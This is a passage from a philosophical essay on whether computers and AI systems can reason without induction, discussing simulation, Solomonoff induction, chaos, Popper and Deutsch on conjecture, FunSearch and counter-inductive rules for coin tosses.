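The simulation then works out the acceleration at the new angle and repeats the procedure. Shorter steps reduce the error roughly in proportion. A patient person could check every line and would find only the equation, the starting angle and arithmetic. If the equation leaves out friction, the simulation will too, however fast the computer is.

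Beisbart and Norton contrast inference of this kind with discovery, which requires contact with the world. Henry Cavendish discovered how strongly lead masses attract each other by building a delicate balance and watching it move. A programmer could simulate his balance, but she would have to type in the strength of gravity first.

Monte Carlo simulations don't add evidence about nature, although they may seem to because they use random numbers that nobody knows in advance. Beisbart and Norton used one to estimate π/4, which is about 0.7854. The computer draws random numbers r between 0 and 1, works out √(1 − r²) for each, and takes the average. With 100 numbers the answer was 0.816, with 1,000 it was 0.796, and with 10,000 it was 0.785. The method works because the variation between draws averages out. A scientist who takes her random numbers from a Geiger counter could get much the same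 answer from a few lines of code that produce similar-looking numbers, so the simulation gives her no evidence about the Geiger counter. The result is only very probably close to the truth, so a Monte Carlo simulation is not strictly a deduction about the quantity it estimates. Compared with an ordinary calculation, it adds a chance of error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

Other philosophers think that simulations are closer to experiments. Paul Humphreys put Monte Carlo methods in a middle ground that he called "numerical experimentation". Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, goes further and holds that computer simulation studies are material experiments in a straightforward sense, because the scientist sets up a physical machine and watches what it does. Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert, in *Computer simulations as experiments*, agree that scientists often use simulations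 as experiments and get data from them about the systems they study, but they deny that this is because the computer is a physical object.

Parker's description seems fair, but it doesn't help a machine do without induction. If running a storm simulation is an experiment, the scientist observes a computer. To conclude anything about storms, she needs a reason to think that storms and the programmed computer behave alike, and she can get that only from a model of storms that observation supports.

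In practice, the models are also less secure than the pendulum example suggests. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the computer has solved the equations accurately, from validation, which checks that the equations represent the real system well enough for the purpose. The main way to validate a model is to compare its output with observations, but people often run simulations because observations are scarce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* adds that the equations are usually a compromise between what describes the phenomenon best and what a computer can handle. Modellers sometimes choose equations whose faults cancel out errors in the calculation. More computing power would make some of these compromises unnecessary, but it would not show whether the better equations were true.

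### When a machine learns the rules

One reply is that a machine could learn the laws for itself. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, learned a model of the games it planned in by playing them, without being given a simulator, and it matched AlphaZero at chess. Researchers call such a learned simulator a world model. Many recent ones produce video. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene from a text description without hand-coded physics, lets the user move around in it, and keeps it consistent for a few minutes.

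A network learns a world model from recorded cases, so the model is itself a product of induction. We should therefore expect it to be least reliable in situations least like those cases, which is where a simulator would be most useful. The evidence so far mostly supports this expectation.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, tested this with simple shapes that move and collide according to classical mechanics. They trained video models on clips of the shapes and had them continue new clips. The models did extremely well when the new clips resembled the training data, and they got better at new combinations of familiar elements with larger models and more data. But they failed with values outside the range they had seen, such as unfamiliar speeds, and scaling did not fix this. They seemed to copy the closest training example instead of applying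 a law of motion, and to judge closeness more by colour than by speed. Colour doesn't affect how the shapes collide, so it is the wrong respect in which to expect the future to resemble the past.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, which should have been easy if it had learned something like Newton's law of gravity from the orbits. Instead, the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law, which changed depending on which solar systems the researchers tested. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting orbits but for little else.

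These experiments show that very accurate prediction within the training data is weak evidence that a model has found the law behind the data. Newton's theory also began with observations, but it turned out to apply to tides and cannonballs as well as planets. Someone who has seen only a world model's forecasts of orbits cannot tell whether the model would also apply that widely. The experiments used fairly small models built for the purpose, so they do not show what the largest systems of 2026 can do.

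### Running every possible program

With unlimited computing power, a machine that did not know the laws could try all of them by running every possible program and discarding those whose output disagrees with what it has observed. This is the most extreme form of the proposal, and mathematicians have studied it in detail.

Adaptive Agents' *Induction and AI* (an essay last revised in 2026) starts with a puzzle about what comes next in the sequence B123A, A231B, B312A, A123B. Most people answer B231A, because the letters swap places each time and the digits rotate. Someone who already knows this rule can produce the sequence mechanically, which the essay treats as deduction. Inferring the rule from the sequence is induction, which is harder because many rules fit.

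In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a way of weighing all the rules at once. Solomonoff induction is an ideal predictor that gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. If x is the data so far, its total weight is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here U is the programming language (strictly, a machine that runs programs written in it), |p| is the length of program p, and the sum covers every program whose output begins with x. The weight of a program is the chance of writing it by accident, if someone tosses a coin for each bit. The language must be one in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so that the weights add up to no more than 1. To predict whether the next digit will be 1, the ideal predictor divides the weight of the programs that continue with 1 by the weight of all those that fit so far:

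$$P(1 \mid x) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}$$

(Solomonoff's weights can leave a little probability unassigned, because some programs print x and then nothing more, but this makes no difference to the example below.)

Suppose the data are 0101010101 and, to keep the sum short, that only two programs fit. The first is 10 bits long and prints 01 for ever. The second is 20 bits long, prints 01 five times and then prints only 1s. Their weights are

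$$2^{-10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{-20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

The shorter program therefore has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, and the predictor gives a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent, to the next digit being 0. If the digit is 1, the predictor discards the shorter program and gives all the weight to the longer one.

The method has a remarkable guarantee. Suppose the data really come from some program L bits long, and the machine always bets on whichever next digit has more weight behind it. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight disappears. The total was at most 1 to begin with, so after m mistakes at most 2<sup>−m</sup> is left. But the true program never drops out, and it has a weight of 2<sup>−L</sup>. So

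$$2^{-L} \le 2^{-m}, \quad\text{which means}\quad m \le L$$

If a 20-bit program generates the data, the machine will make at most 20 mistakes, however long it goes on.

But this is still induction. Both programs in the example reproduce the ten observed digits, so running them for longer shows what each predicts but not which is right. The machine chooses between them by preferring the shorter program, a preference it had before it saw any data. The guarantee also assumes that some program generates the data, and it does not specify when the mistakes will come, so the next prediction could always be wrong.

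As with "grue", which hypotheses count as simple depends on the language. In another language, the program that switches to 1s might take 10 bits and the one that alternates forever 20, which would reverse the odds. Defenders reply that any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translating program. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, no program gets more than 1,000 bits longer, so a predictor in the 20-bit world would now make at most 1,020 mistakes. This is a good reply for very long sequences, but it doesn't help much with predicting the eleventh digit from the first ten, because a 1,000-bit difference in length can change a program's weight by a factor of up to 2<sup>1,000</sup>.

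No actual computer could carry out the method anyway. The machine has to run a program to find out whether it produces the data, and the program may run for ever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved that no program can detect this in every case, which is the basic reason Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. The Adaptive Agents essay notes a way round this for smaller problems. Shane Legg showed in 2006 that a single program can learn to predict every program in a finite class, though it must be about as complex as the most complex program in the class. The essay describes this as turning induction into deduction. That is true once we accept that the source of the data belongs to the class, but the machine cannot establish this by running the programs.

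### How far ahead a correct model can see

Suppose now that someone simply gives the machine the correct laws. It also needs the present state of the world, and in many systems a tiny error in the state becomes a large one. This is what mathematicians call chaos. If errors double at every step, an initial error of one millionth of the whole range grows to the size of the range in about 20 steps, since 2<sup>20</sup> is roughly a million. In general an initial error ε lasts for about

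$$n = \log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. Measuring the starting state a million times more precisely reduces the error to a millionth of a millionth, which lasts about 40 steps. So a million times more precision buys only about 20 more steps, and the next 20 cost another factor of a million.

Computing power cannot make up for missing information about the starting state. Sotala gives the example of weather forecasting, where there are few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary. Averages often stay predictable for longer than details. A forecaster can be confident that July in London will be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day. A rational machine would assign probabilities to the details it could not compute, as Laplace thought people have to.

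Some systems are hard to predict even from an exact starting state. For small swings, a formula gives a pendulum's angle at any time, so nobody needs to compute the swings in between. Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes have no such shortcut, and that the only way to find out what they do is to go through every step. He called this computational irreducibility. His favourite example, Rule 30, starts with a row of 0s containing a single 1. Each cell becomes 1 in the next row if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and shows no obvious pattern. Nobody has found a quick way to compute its millionth entry, or proved that there isn't one.

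A simulator can still predict an irreducible process if it runs faster than the process. That is possible for a storm or a chemical reaction, but not for the whole universe, because the simulator would be part of what it had to simulate.

David Wolpert, who also published the first no-free-lunch theorems, proved a limit of this last kind in *Physical limits of inference* (2008). It does not depend on chaos, the speed of the computer or what the laws of physics are. Imagine a machine that answers questions at noon by means of a lamp, which is on for yes and off for no. Someone asks it, "Will your lamp be off at noon?" If the lamp is on, the machine has answered yes, and it is wrong. If the lamp is off, it has answered no, and it is wrong again. Wolpert proved that every device that predicts, observes or remembers has some question of this sort that it must get wrong. (Hilary Putnam used a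 similar trick against learning programs.)

He also proved that two devices cannot each be able to predict the other if people can set their questions independently. Suppose we ask device A whether B will answer yes, and ask B whether A will answer no. If both are right, A says yes exactly when B does, and B says yes exactly when A says no, which is impossible. So the universe could contain at most one device like the one Laplace imagined, and even that one could not answer every question about itself. But the theorem does not rule out a device that predicts the weather, the economy and most other things extremely well.

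### How much simulation could still gain

Sotala's main point is that limits on prediction matter less if people are nowhere near them, and it is a strong one. Sotala reviewed research on human expertise and divided expertise into recognising familiar patterns and running mental simulations. A firefighter may recognise a typical garage fire at once, but has to imagine what will happen to a trapped person's body if the harness goes on in a particular place. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people tend to simulate no more than about three causal factors and six changes of state, and suspected that working memory was the reason. Computer models can have tens of thousands of variables. An AI system might also investigate many parts of a question in parallel without losing track of the whole.

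Sotala's best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest with questions such as whether Greece would still be in the EU on a certain date. The project scored forecasters from 0 to 2, where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.5. After a year, the best forecasters, called "superforecasters", scored 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants. A year later, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 0.07. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Since some people can forecast three times as far ahead as others, the best human forecasters are probably not at the limit of what is possible.

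It is less clear that these forecasters did better because they simulated more. Some spent only a few hours a day on many questions, and Sotala infers that they probably did not consider vastly more factors than their rivals. He takes this as a sign that a machine could gain a lot from modestly larger simulations. But it could equally mean that the superforecasters chose better factors because they had a better model.

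Another of Sotala's examples suggests the same thing. A professor predicted how the Polish economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy, using a model that included only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Much of his prediction was correct, but the government was more cautious about closing unproductive factories than it had said it would be. Sotala notes that the professor could add this caution to his next model. He could not have discovered it by running the old model with more computing power, because that model had no variable for it.

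Sotala accepts that a machine needs outside data to find out whether its model of human behaviour is accurate. He argues that much of this already exists in videos, forums, emails and scientific papers, so the machine could test its predictions against records without waiting for new events. He thinks mathematics and software security would need little contact with the outside world, whereas physics would probably need new experiments. This is a good reply to people who think learning from the world must be slow, but the machine would still need evidence. Recorded data are also of limited use for some questions, and Sotala mentions that the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away.

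Simulation could plausibly take AI systems well past human experts in many fields, and they might predict events for which people can see no precedent. To an observer this could look like reasoning without induction. Sotala compares such a system to a strong player of a game, who cannot work out a winning plan on the first move but keeps adapting as the position changes. But the rules of a game stay fixed, whereas outside a game the system would sometimes also have to revise its idea of the rules by induction from what it had just observed.

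## Can a machine form hypotheses that its data do not suggest?

The philosopher Karl Popper would not have called such a revision induction. In his view, people learn about the world by guessing and then looking for mistakes in their guesses. Someone proposes that all swans are white, and others look for swans of another colour. A single black swan refutes the proposal, though no number of white ones could prove it. Popper called the two stages conjecture and refutation, and thought induction played no part in either.

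If he was right that nobody uses induction, it doesn't matter much whether a machine can escape it. It matters more whether a machine can form a hypothesis that no record of past cases suggests, as people sometimes seem to do.

### Justifying a hypothesis and finding one

Popper claimed that observations never justify a general hypothesis, and also that hypotheses do not come from observations. Someone can accept either claim without the other. Hume, for example, thought that people generalise from experience although nothing justifies it. The Victorian philosopher William Whewell thought that no rule could produce a discovery, and many philosophers who agree with him still hold that favourable instances support a hypothesis once someone has thought of it.

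In *Machine Guessing*, Miller accepts Hume's argument that induction cannot be justified, and concludes that knowledge does not need justifying. In his view, a scientist is rational because she exposes her guesses to criticism, using deduction. For example, the hypothesis that all swans are white implies that the next swan will be white, so if that swan is black, the hypothesis is false.

Popper also denied that seeing another white swan makes "all swans are white" more probable. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, repeat an argument for this. The statement is equivalent to "everything that isn't white isn't a swan". If a white swan supports the first statement, a red pen supports the second, and therefore also the first, which seems absurd. Velthoven and Marcus regard this as a problem for AI because much of AI works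 by adjusting probabilities to fit observations.

A Bayesian can reply that the red pen does support the hypothesis, but only a tiny bit. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that one swan in ten is black. A swan picked at random is certain to be white if all swans are, and has a probability of 0.9 of being white on the rival hypothesis. A white one therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "all swans are white" by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Now pick a random object from a billion non-white ones, of which 100 are black swans if the rival is true. Finding that it is not a swan multiplies the odds by only

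$$\frac{1}{1 - 100/1{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.0000001$$

Part of Popper's point survives this reply. Seeing a white swan today does not favour "all swans are white" over "all swans are white until 2030", because both predicted it. When hypotheses make definite predictions, Bayes's rule removes the ones that fail, which is what Popper called refutation. Any preference among the survivors comes from the prior, which Miller would call a guess. He points out that managing credences is entirely deduction within probability theory. The two sides disagree less about how to build a machine than their language suggests.

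### Why the guess comes first

Miller's argument about discovery begins with a creature that benefits from doing something once. Suppose a pigeon pecks a red disc on the left of its cage and grain falls out. It could now expect grain from pecking anything, from pecking red things or from pecking on the left. The peck belongs to all three types, and nothing about it shows which one matters. Even if the pigeon knows that there is a regularity, it still has to classify the peck correctly.

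Miller concludes that the general idea must come before the experience, either inherited or guessed. Experience can then only rule ideas out. If the pigeon expects grain from every red disc and one yields nothing, it can learn that this expectation was wrong, but not which expectation to try next.

Learning machines face the same difficulty. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that most conventional machine-learning methods describe each example by a fixed list of attributes that someone believed to be relevant. A program that receives only the colours of the discs can't form a hypothesis about their positions. Large neural networks learn many of their own attributes, but they are also biased towards some functions before training begins. A follower of Popper could say that the network's design and initial bias are the conjecture, and that the data are used to criticise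 it.

Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, try to reconcile Popper with the engineers by distinguishing two senses of "induction". "Baconian" induction reasons from particular cases to universal statements and is supposed to justify them. Nielson and Elton agree with Popper that this does not exist. "Statistical" induction does exist, and it produces useful rules of thumb without certainty or justification. The discussion of machines so far has used "induction" in this statistical sense, so Popper's denial of Baconian induction does not show that neural networks do something other than statistical induction. Nielson and Elton still deny that scientific explanations come from statistical induction.

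None of this shows that a machine couldn't conjecture. Popper thought a theory could come from anything, including a hunch, and Miller defines a guess as something that rules do not constrain. If the origin of a guess doesn't matter, a random-number generator is as good a source as a dream. Miller is dismissive of machine learning for a different reason. He allows that learning machines may be impressive engineering, but he thinks they do nothing to solve Hume's problem, because people had to guess that the machines' procedures would suit the task.

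### Deutsch and the missing program

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, drew a much stronger conclusion from Popper. His essay "Creative blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program with every mental ability characteristic of people. His argument has roughly four steps.

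1. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object as finely as we like. The brain is a physical object, so AGI must be possible.
2. What distinguishes people from everything else we know of is that they create new explanations.
3. They do this by conjecture and criticism, not by extracting theories from experience.
4. Nobody understands this process well enough to program it, and researchers who think that minds turn experiences and rewards into ideas are looking in the wrong place.

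Deutsch concluded that the obstacle to AGI was philosophical and that the field had made no progress toward it in sixty years. But he thought it plausible that the breakthrough needed only one more idea.

Readers on the forum LessWrong discussed two examples from the full essay in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. In one, Deutsch had looked at calendars thousands of times and always seen a year beginning with "19", yet he was not surprised when the years began with "20". A commenter answered that only a learner with very little data would have been surprised. A learner that had also seen 1909 turn into 1910, or had learned some arithmetic, would expect 2000 to follow 1999. This seems right, so the example counts only against crude extrapolation.

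The other example is a program that explains dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers postulate to account for the movements of galaxies. We cannot specify this program by listing the acceptable answers, because then we would have created the explanations ourselves. But a programmer can often write a test for an answer without knowing the answer. For example, a program can check whether 89 and 97 are factors of 8,633 by multiplying them. Explanations are harder to check, because many bad hypotheses about dark matter would fit the existing data, just as "all emeralds are grue" fits every emerald observed so far.

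In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that Bayesian updating can adjust or choose among existing guesses but cannot produce new ones. He also objects to fixed goals. Chess programs have improved by focusing ever more narrowly on moves that lead to a win, whereas an AGI could decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead, or to invent another game. Deutsch infers that programmers will have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

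That inference is doubtful. Natural selection kept whatever got genes copied, a very narrow criterion, yet it produced people who invent games. Deutsch himself describes human evolution as the only known case of thought getting started. He objects to evolving an AGI in a virtual environment because it would cause vast suffering and might produce a culture that never progresses, but he does not claim that it couldn't work.

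### Larson on abduction

The computer scientist Erik Larson reached a similar conclusion without relying on Popper. According to a review from the Independent Institute, the main argument of his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* is that no computer is as intelligent as a person, because a machine would need abduction to match human intelligence and nobody can yet write a program that does it.

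In the Mind Matters interview *Did Alan Turing's Change of Heart Set AI on the Wrong Path?*, Larson argues that AI researchers have built only deductive and inductive systems, and that an inductive system cannot handle anything new. New situations are common in ordinary life. A mother who finds a half-eaten sandwich on the kitchen counter, for example, may guess that her son realised he was late for work, even if this has never happened before. Researchers have tried to build abductive systems, which would make such guesses. But according to TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, Larson regards abductive logic programming as a variant of deduction, and Bayesian networks, which represent how causes and effects depend on one another, as a variant of induction.

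Miller points out that people use "abduction" both for inventing a hypothesis and for choosing the best of several existing ones. Machines can clearly do the second. For example, a diagnostic program can pick the fault that best explains a set of readings if it is given a list of possible faults and the probability of each reading under each fault. So Larson's argument has to be about inventing hypotheses.

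Even then, his conclusion does not follow from his premises. Nobody knows how to write down the rules for recognising a face, but neural networks learned to recognise faces from examples. A network might likewise have learned to invent hypotheses even though nobody could have programmed it to, and we can only find out by testing it.

### The birds and the Wright brothers

Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that people form theories before they have the data and then act to produce the data they need, whereas AI systems predict from what has already happened. Their main example is powered flight.

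In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte noted that no bird above 50 pounds could fly. Ostriches and emus stay on the ground, and turkeys take off with difficulty. He concluded that no machine could carry a person in flight, and the astronomer Simon Newcomb and the physicist Lord Kelvin agreed. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. Felin and Holweg think that, on this evidence, no rational Bayesian should have believed in human flight. The Wrights believed in it anyway, which led them to divide the task into lift, propulsion and steering and to run experiments on each. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch between belief and evidence a "data-belief asymmetry", and they regard it as essential for new knowledge.

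They also imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then. Nearly all of those texts would put the earth at the centre of the universe, so the model's output would describe Galileo as deluded. It would probably be more favourable to Tycho Brahe's astrology, which was popular with educated people.

The history is instructive, but I-beams and engines aside, LeConte's mistake was not that he respected his data too much. He considered too few hypotheses. His records contained the weights of birds and whether they flew, and the best rule those two columns allow is a weight limit. An engineer today would write the lift of a wing as

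$$\text{lift} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, v^2 S\, C$$

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing and C a number that depends on its shape and angle. Doubling the speed quadruples the lift, so a heavy machine can fly if it goes fast enough. The Wrights' aircraft weighed about 600 pounds without its pilot, twelve times LeConte's limit. Bayesian methods do not restrict anyone to the columns in the table. A reasoner can give probabilities to models that contain quantities nobody has measured yet, work out what each model predicts, and run the experiment on which they disagree.

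The Wrights also didn't need to believe that they would probably succeed. Suppose an inventor gives flight a credence of 0.02, the experiments cost 1 unit of utility, and success is worth 200. The expected gain is

$$0.02 \times 200 - 1 = 3$$

so she should experiment, while agreeing with Kelvin that she will most likely fail. Her belief fits the evidence, and only her choice of what to try goes beyond it. Felin and Holweg concede that they picked a case that turned out well, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or ahead of its time. It is hard for people as well as machines.

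A more serious difficulty for the Bayesian is that she needs to have thought of a hypothesis before she can give it a probability. One of the LessWrong commenters mentions a proposal by the physicist E. T. Jaynes to reserve some probability for "other hypotheses". Suppose a machine gives 0.6 to one theory, 0.3 to another and 0.1 to "something else". It then observes an event that has a probability of 0.01 under either theory and, it assumes, 0.2 under something else. The new credence in something else is

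$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 0.69$$

The machine now has good reason to look for a new theory, but the calculation does not supply one. The 0.2 figure is also hard to defend, because nobody can work out what an unknown theory predicts.

The thought experiment about 1633 works best against a model that only repeats what most texts say. Felin and Holweg were writing about the language models of early 2024, and they accept that future systems might replicate the kinds of human reasoning they describe. Developers can also reward a model for solutions that pass a test, even if few texts contain them. In 1633, a program that tested theories against observations could have used the phases of Venus, which Galileo had seen through his telescope, as evidence against Ptolemy's system, which could not produce them.

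### Guessing and checking by machine

The most direct reply to Deutsch and Larson is that a machine can guess at random and discard the guesses that fail. In principle, this produces every hypothesis that anyone can write down, including those that no data suggest. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion made this argument, and another replied that nobody would take a Go program seriously if it considered every possible sequence of moves.

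The numbers support the second commenter. There are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, strings of 100 bits, which is about the length of a program a dozen characters long. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. A practical generator has to concentrate on promising guesses, and the obvious way to choose them is to use what it has learned from past successes. Felin and Holweg could object that such a machine is still looking backwards, but it would use past data only to choose which guesses to test first, and would keep or reject each guess based on the test.

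Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, shows how this works. One of its problems was to find large "cap sets". In eight dimensions, a cap set is a collection of points, chosen from the 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lie on a line. Lines wrap round from 2 to 0. The researchers wrote most of a program that builds such a set one point at a time, but left out the part that decides which point to try next. A language model wrote many versions of that part, a computer ran each version and measured the resulting set, and the best versions went back to the model as examples to improve on. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

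The result is easy to check. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer goes through the 130,816 pairs and confirms that the third point is never in the set. Nobody had found a cap set of that size before, so the model did not copy this construction from its training data. The successful program can reasonably be called a conjecture that survived criticism. But people chose the problem, wrote most of the program and decided that larger sets were better, so FunSearch still resembles Deutsch's chess program with its fixed goal.

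### Tests of new ideas

Felin and Holweg cite a test by the AI researcher François Chollet as a way to find out whether a system can solve problems it has not memorised. Each task contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Felin and Holweg thought the test exposed the limits of AI systems at the time.

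Scores on the original version of the test have risen sharply since early 2024, which suggests that AI systems do more than repeat answers they have seen. But a puzzle designer had already thought of every rule, and developers can train their models on similar puzzles, so the results do not show that a model can find a kind of rule that is new to everyone.

In an earlier experiment, expert reviewers judged research ideas from a language model to be more novel than those from human researchers. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested untried ideas from both sources by having 43 researchers each carry out one assigned at random. When reviewers assessed the finished projects, scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, including scores for novelty. The model could evidently produce hypotheses that looked new, but it was worse than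 the experts at producing ones that held up. This fits the view that criticizing hypotheses is harder than generating them, though the model is older than those of 2026.

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the criticism. If a model writes its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. The check shows that the theorem follows from its premises, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what the model claims to have proved, and whether the result is new or interesting.

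A model that proves a new theorem has found something that its training data did not contain, which is some evidence that it can form conjectures. The theorem was already implicit in the axioms, but finding a proof usually requires guessing which intermediate statements are true and useful, and the axioms don't show which ones are. Such a proof is weaker evidence that a model can conjecture explanations of the physical world, because no program can check those from axioms alone.

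A new theorem also does not show whether a model can choose its own problems, an ability Deutsch now emphasises. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a conversation in September 2025 in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Deutsch about a future model that solved quantum gravity. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he would accept this as convincing evidence of general intelligence if the model could also explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it.

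The history of a discovery can also help show what a model contributed. Suppose a company announces that its model has discovered a new enzyme, and a group of biologists replies that it had studied the enzyme for years and shared its findings with the model. The model may have done little more than infer the conclusion if those findings already pointed to it, but it may have supplied the missing hypothesis if they did not. Laboratory tests could not settle which happened, because the company's description of the enzyme could be accurate in either case, but a full record of what the biologists told the model might.

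## Could a machine reason against induction and keep doing so?

A machine that can produce many hypotheses still has to decide which to trust, and it would normally favour the ones that have predicted well so far. Counter-induction reverses this preference. A counter-inductive reasoner expects that what has happened so far will be less likely to happen next, like a gambler who thinks tails is due after a run of heads. A programmer can write such a machine in a few lines of code, but it is harder to see what would make the machine stop reasoning this way.

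### Two rules for a coin

Laplace proposed a rule for predicting repeated events. If a coin has landed heads k times in n tosses, his rule gives the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. A counter-inductive version of the rule swaps the counts of heads and tails, which gives (n − k + 1)/(n + 2).

$$P_{\text{Laplace}} = \frac{k+1}{n+2} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{counter}} = \frac{n-k+1}{n+2}$$

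Both rules start by giving heads a probability of 0.5. After eight heads in eight tosses, Laplace's rule raises it to 0.9 and the counter-inductive rule lowers it to 0.1.

The second rule is coherent. Its probabilities for heads and tails are never negative and always add up to 1. Multiplying them toss by toss gives a probability for every possible series of tosses, and applying Bayes's rule to those probabilities gives the same predictions as the original rule. So no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent that bets according to the rule.

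The counter-inductive rule is exactly right for at least one process. Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds a ball of the other colour. After n draws, k of them red, the urn holds n + 2 balls, of which n − k + 1 are red, so the rule gives the true chance of red on the next draw. If she adds a ball of the same colour instead, Laplace's rule is exactly right.

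The two rules differ enormously over a long run of heads. Before the first toss, they gave ten heads in a row these probabilities:

$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\cdots\times\frac{10}{11} = \frac{1}{11} \qquad\qquad \frac12\times\frac13\times\cdots\times\frac{1}{11} = \frac{1}{39{,}916{,}800}$$

The counter-inductive rule does better on some other series. It assigns a probability of 1/462 to ten tosses that strictly alternate between heads and tails, compared with 1/2,772 under Laplace's rule.

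### What ten heads would teach the machine

Suppose an agent trusts the two rules equally and then sees ten heads. Bayes's rule multiplies its odds in favor of Laplace's rule by 3,628,800, the ratio of the two probabilities above. The agent now trusts Laplace's rule almost completely and expects another head with a probability of about 11/12. An open-minded agent therefore gives up counter-induction quickly when the world is regular.

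But the agent might judge its rules counter-inductively too. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) repeats the philosopher Wesley Salmon's argument that a counter-inductivist can copy the circular defence of induction that Hume rejected, by arguing that counter-induction will succeed in future because it has failed so far. If the agent reverses the odds after ten heads, it favours the counter-inductive rule by 3,628,800 to 1, and each further head makes it more confident in that rule even though the rule keeps failing.

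This agent's forecasts about the coin are still coherent, because any rule that turns past tosses into a probability for the next one defines a probability for every series. But if the agent treats its trust in the two rules as a credence, Bayes's rule requires that trust to move the other way, and a bookmaker could exploit the difference. An agent can avoid this problem by giving the counter-inductive rule a credence of 1 from the start. It is then certain that heads and tails will balance out in the long run, and no finite run of heads contradicts that, so a coherent machine could reason against induction for ever.

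### When a reversal is the right thing to expect

Expecting a reversal is sometimes correct. Suppose an urn contains five red and five black balls, and someone draws balls without putting them back. After four reds in a row, only one of the six remaining balls is red, so the chance of another red has fallen from 1/2 to 1/6. With R red balls among N at the start, the chance after k reds in n draws is

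$$\frac{R-k}{N-n}$$

(After four reds, the counter-inductive rule also happens to give 1/6.)

But the person needs to know what was in the urn. If she knows only that it held ten balls, and considers every number of reds from none to ten equally likely, Laplace's rule gives the right answer even though she doesn't put the balls back. Each red ball she draws leaves one fewer in the urn, but it is also evidence that the urn started with many reds, and the second effect is larger. A card player who has seen three aces expects fewer because he knows what the pack contains, but a gambler who applies the same reasoning to a coin is making a mistake, because a toss doesn't use up any heads.

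### Reichenbach's defence of induction

Coherence permits counter-induction, so a case against it needs another basis. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach offered such a case in the 1930s, without assuming that nature is regular. He discussed the straight rule, which uses the share of heads in a series of coin tosses so far as the estimate of the long-run share. If the share approaches a limit as the tosses go on, the rule's estimate will eventually get as close to that limit as anyone likes. If it does not, there is no limit for any method to find. *Reichenbach's Transcendental Probability* (2013) calls this a vindication of induction because it gives people the prospect of scientific progress whenever progress is possible.

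Reichenbach's argument counts against the counter-inductive rule. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, that rule's probability for heads tends towards 0.3. But Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, lists several weaknesses in the argument, including that infinitely many other methods also converge on the limiting frequency. One such method could reason counter-inductively for the first million tosses and use the straight rule after that, and the argument would support it just as strongly as the straight rule.

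Sterkenburg thinks the most damaging objection is that a method can succeed even when the relative frequency has no limit. Suppose a machine prints one 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. The share of 1s swings between about one third and two thirds for ever, but anyone who spots the pattern can predict every digit. A clairvoyant could also predict a series with no pattern at all. Reichenbach replied that someone using the straight rule would notice a clairvoyant's high rate of success and project it into the future. He did not make this idea precise, and it is hard to see how one rule could extrapolate from the events and the forecasters at once.

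### Schurz's induction about methods

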